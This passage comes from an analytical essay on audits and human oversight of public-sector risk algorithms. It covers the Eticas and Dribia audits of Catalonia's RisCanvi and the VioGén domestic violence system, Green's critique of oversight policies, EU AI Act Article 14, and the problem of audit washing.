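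Two audits followed, with very different levels of access. Eticas, a Spanish auditing company, worked from outside, interviewing prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analyzing public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. It concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable and that many of the professionals who used it didn't understand how it worked. The tool's designer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, objected that RisCanvi had changed substantially since 2015 (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*).

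The Catalan justice department commissioned the other audit from Dribia, a data company, and gave the company access to the records and the software. *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) found accuracy similar to that of COMPAS and no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version of RisCanvi. But the short version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30.

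With access to the data, Dribia could also count errors. The full version gave a high rating for general reoffending to only 19% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, and to 6% of those who did not. The department had set the cutoffs so that few people would wrongly get a high rating, which meant missing most of those who reoffended. A lower cutoff would identify more of them but also wrongly give more people a high rating, and the auditors thought experts should decide where to set it.

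Only someone with inside access could have discovered that the software had no documentation and that any change to it depended on a single consultant at an outside supplier. A list of the factors that influenced a score would not have shown either problem.

But Dribia examined only the algorithm's results, not how staff used them. Staff can change a rating they think is wrong. An official told Pascual (*RisCanvi*, 2021) that they did so in only 1% of cases, while Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* puts the figure at under 5%.

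Dribia recommended a new machine-learning model or, failing that, a review of the cutoffs. It also wanted the department to publish the code, open the data to researchers and produce accuracy reports at least every six months. The new model would show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's rating, and Dribia expected this to help staff interpret the rating. It did not test whether this would help staff catch wrong ratings.

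Catalonia's justice department published the full 87-page report (Departament de Justícia, 2024). It later told the newspaper Ara that the audit had found a "robust predictive capacity". That describes the accuracy figures fairly but leaves out the missed reoffenders and the undocumented software. It remains unclear whether the department has carried out the recommendations.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

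VioGén is a national system that Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk rating, which they can change. The rating affects how much protection the woman gets.

In 2018, Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the offer but never took it up. Eticas then examined VioGén from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the system and only 35% knew their risk score. Interviews like these record experiences that an audit of the software alone would miss, though they can't measure how accurate VioGén is.

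Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) also reports that officers left 95% of the ratings unchanged, and treats this as a sign that they relied on the system instead of their own judgment. The figure comes from a 2014 source. A New York Times investigation later reported a rate of about 95%, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

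Such a high rate says more about overreliance than the override rates in American courts did. In the notation used earlier, b is the share of wrong scores that people follow and p the share of scores that are right. If o is the share of all scores that people override, then

b ≥ 1 − o/(1 − p),

because even if every override corrected a mistake, o limits how many mistakes people could have corrected. If 20% of VioGén's ratings were wrong and officers changed 5% of all ratings, they must have followed at least 75% of the wrong ones. With RisCanvi's 1%, the minimum would be 95%. When judges override a quarter of recommendations, as in Dane County, the formula sets no useful limit.

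However, the 20% is invented, because nobody has established how many ratings are wrong. If only 3% were, officers who changed 5% could have corrected all of them. Staff can also leave a rating unchanged without acting on it. A psychologist in the Catalan prison service told Pascual that a prisoner with a high rating might still get out, perhaps on shorter leave or with an electronic tag.

In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, a new version that drops the "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detail about each victim. The changes followed criticism from Eticas and the New York Times, but the ministry described them as a scheduled update (Spain in English, 2025). The timing alone cannot show that the criticism caused the changes.

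### Ben Green's case against relying on a human overseer

Spanish law requires audits of fully automated administrative decisions. The requirement does not apply to VioGén because an officer signs off on each rating. Eticas argues that independent audits should be mandatory anyway, because officers almost never change the ratings.

Ben Green makes a broader version of this argument in the 2021 article on human oversight mentioned earlier, which surveys 41 policies. Many of these policies let governments use algorithms only if a person supervises the results. Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting wrong recommendations. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty tools seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person supervising.

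Green would require an agency to show that a decision is suitable for an algorithm before adopting one, and to provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a court that wanted to rely on judges to catch PSA errors would need evidence that they do.

The evidence from Allegheny County and the dermatology experiments supports Green's demand, because people there caught some errors but missed many others. But the proof would require many cases. If a court wanted to know whether a new display reduced b from 0.50 to 0.40, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 384 wrong scores in each group. If one score in five is wrong, the two groups together would need roughly 3,800 cases, twice as many as the first year of the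 Dane County trial provided, and someone would still have to establish which scores were wrong.

Requiring evidence first also risks blocking useful tools. While an agency gathers that evidence, its staff keep making decisions without the algorithm, and nobody asks them for equivalent proof that their judgment works. A limited trial with an end date would be a sensible compromise, because it would produce the evidence Green wants without committing the agency to the tool.

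### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is less demanding than Green, who asks for evidence that people override a system in the right cases. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard the output when necessary. A provider might try to comply with an override button and a training slide about automation bias. But the experiment with Wisconsin's warnings suggests that telling people about a tool's limits may not change their decisions.

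In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that Article 14 is written for an official who has time to review each file, the technical skill to interpret a model, and enough support to contradict an expensive system. Spanish officials often have none of these. An official who departs from a rating has to write a justification and takes the blame if something goes wrong, while one who follows it can point to the protocol.

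This is a plausible account of why officials leave so many ratings unchanged, though the article relies on documents rather than observation of officials at work. Its conclusion that the Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice is less convincing, because the requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. RisCanvi and VioGén show how human oversight has worked without Article 14, which gives reason to doubt the rule but does not test it.

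### Can an audit become a formality too?

Audits can also make a system look accountable without holding anyone to account, a danger Gerchick and colleagues call "audit washing." One auditor in their collection declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

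Critics and auditors propose several safeguards, chiefly independence, access, publication and the power to stop a system's use. None of the Spanish or New York audits had all four:

| Audit | Independence | Access to model and data | Publication | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audits | Required, but the employer or vendor commissions the audit | Varies | Summary only | Only if there is no current audit |
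| Eticas on RisCanvi | Not commissioned by the operator | No | Yes | No |
| Eticas on VioGén | Not commissioned by the operator | No | Yes | No |
| Dribia on RisCanvi | Commissioned by the operator | Yes | Yes | No |

An auditor's independence and its access to records tend to conflict, because an operator that can choose its auditor has little reason to open its records to a hostile one. A law could resolve this by giving a public body the right to appoint the auditor and demand the data. Auditors can also have interests of their own. Eticas also audits systems for paying clients, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the company's software for complying with Local Law 144. That does not discredit its findings, but the company stands to gain if more laws require audits.

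Publishing audits helps only if people can find the results and compare them over time. Some employers in New York posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier one. Gerchick and colleagues want the enforcing agency to keep every audit in one public archive, and they want employers to use a standard format that names the tool and its version.

The power to stop a tool's use is the rarest safeguard and the hardest to use well. Under Local Law 144, an employer must stop using a tool that has no recent audit but may keep using one whose audit shows a large disparity. In Bovens's terms, the forum, meaning the body to which the employer answers, can see the conduct but cannot impose a consequence for it. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that if a society is unwilling to leave the operator of a black box any discretion, it has to forbid the black box.

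Switching off a tool can also hurt people. If a court had suspended VioGén in 2022, police would still have had to decide which women to protect first, but with less information. It would be more practical to let the regulator set a deadline for fixing each serious fault and suspend the tool only if the operator missed it. For RisCanvi, the regulator could have set a date by which the justice department had to document the software and justify its cutoffs.
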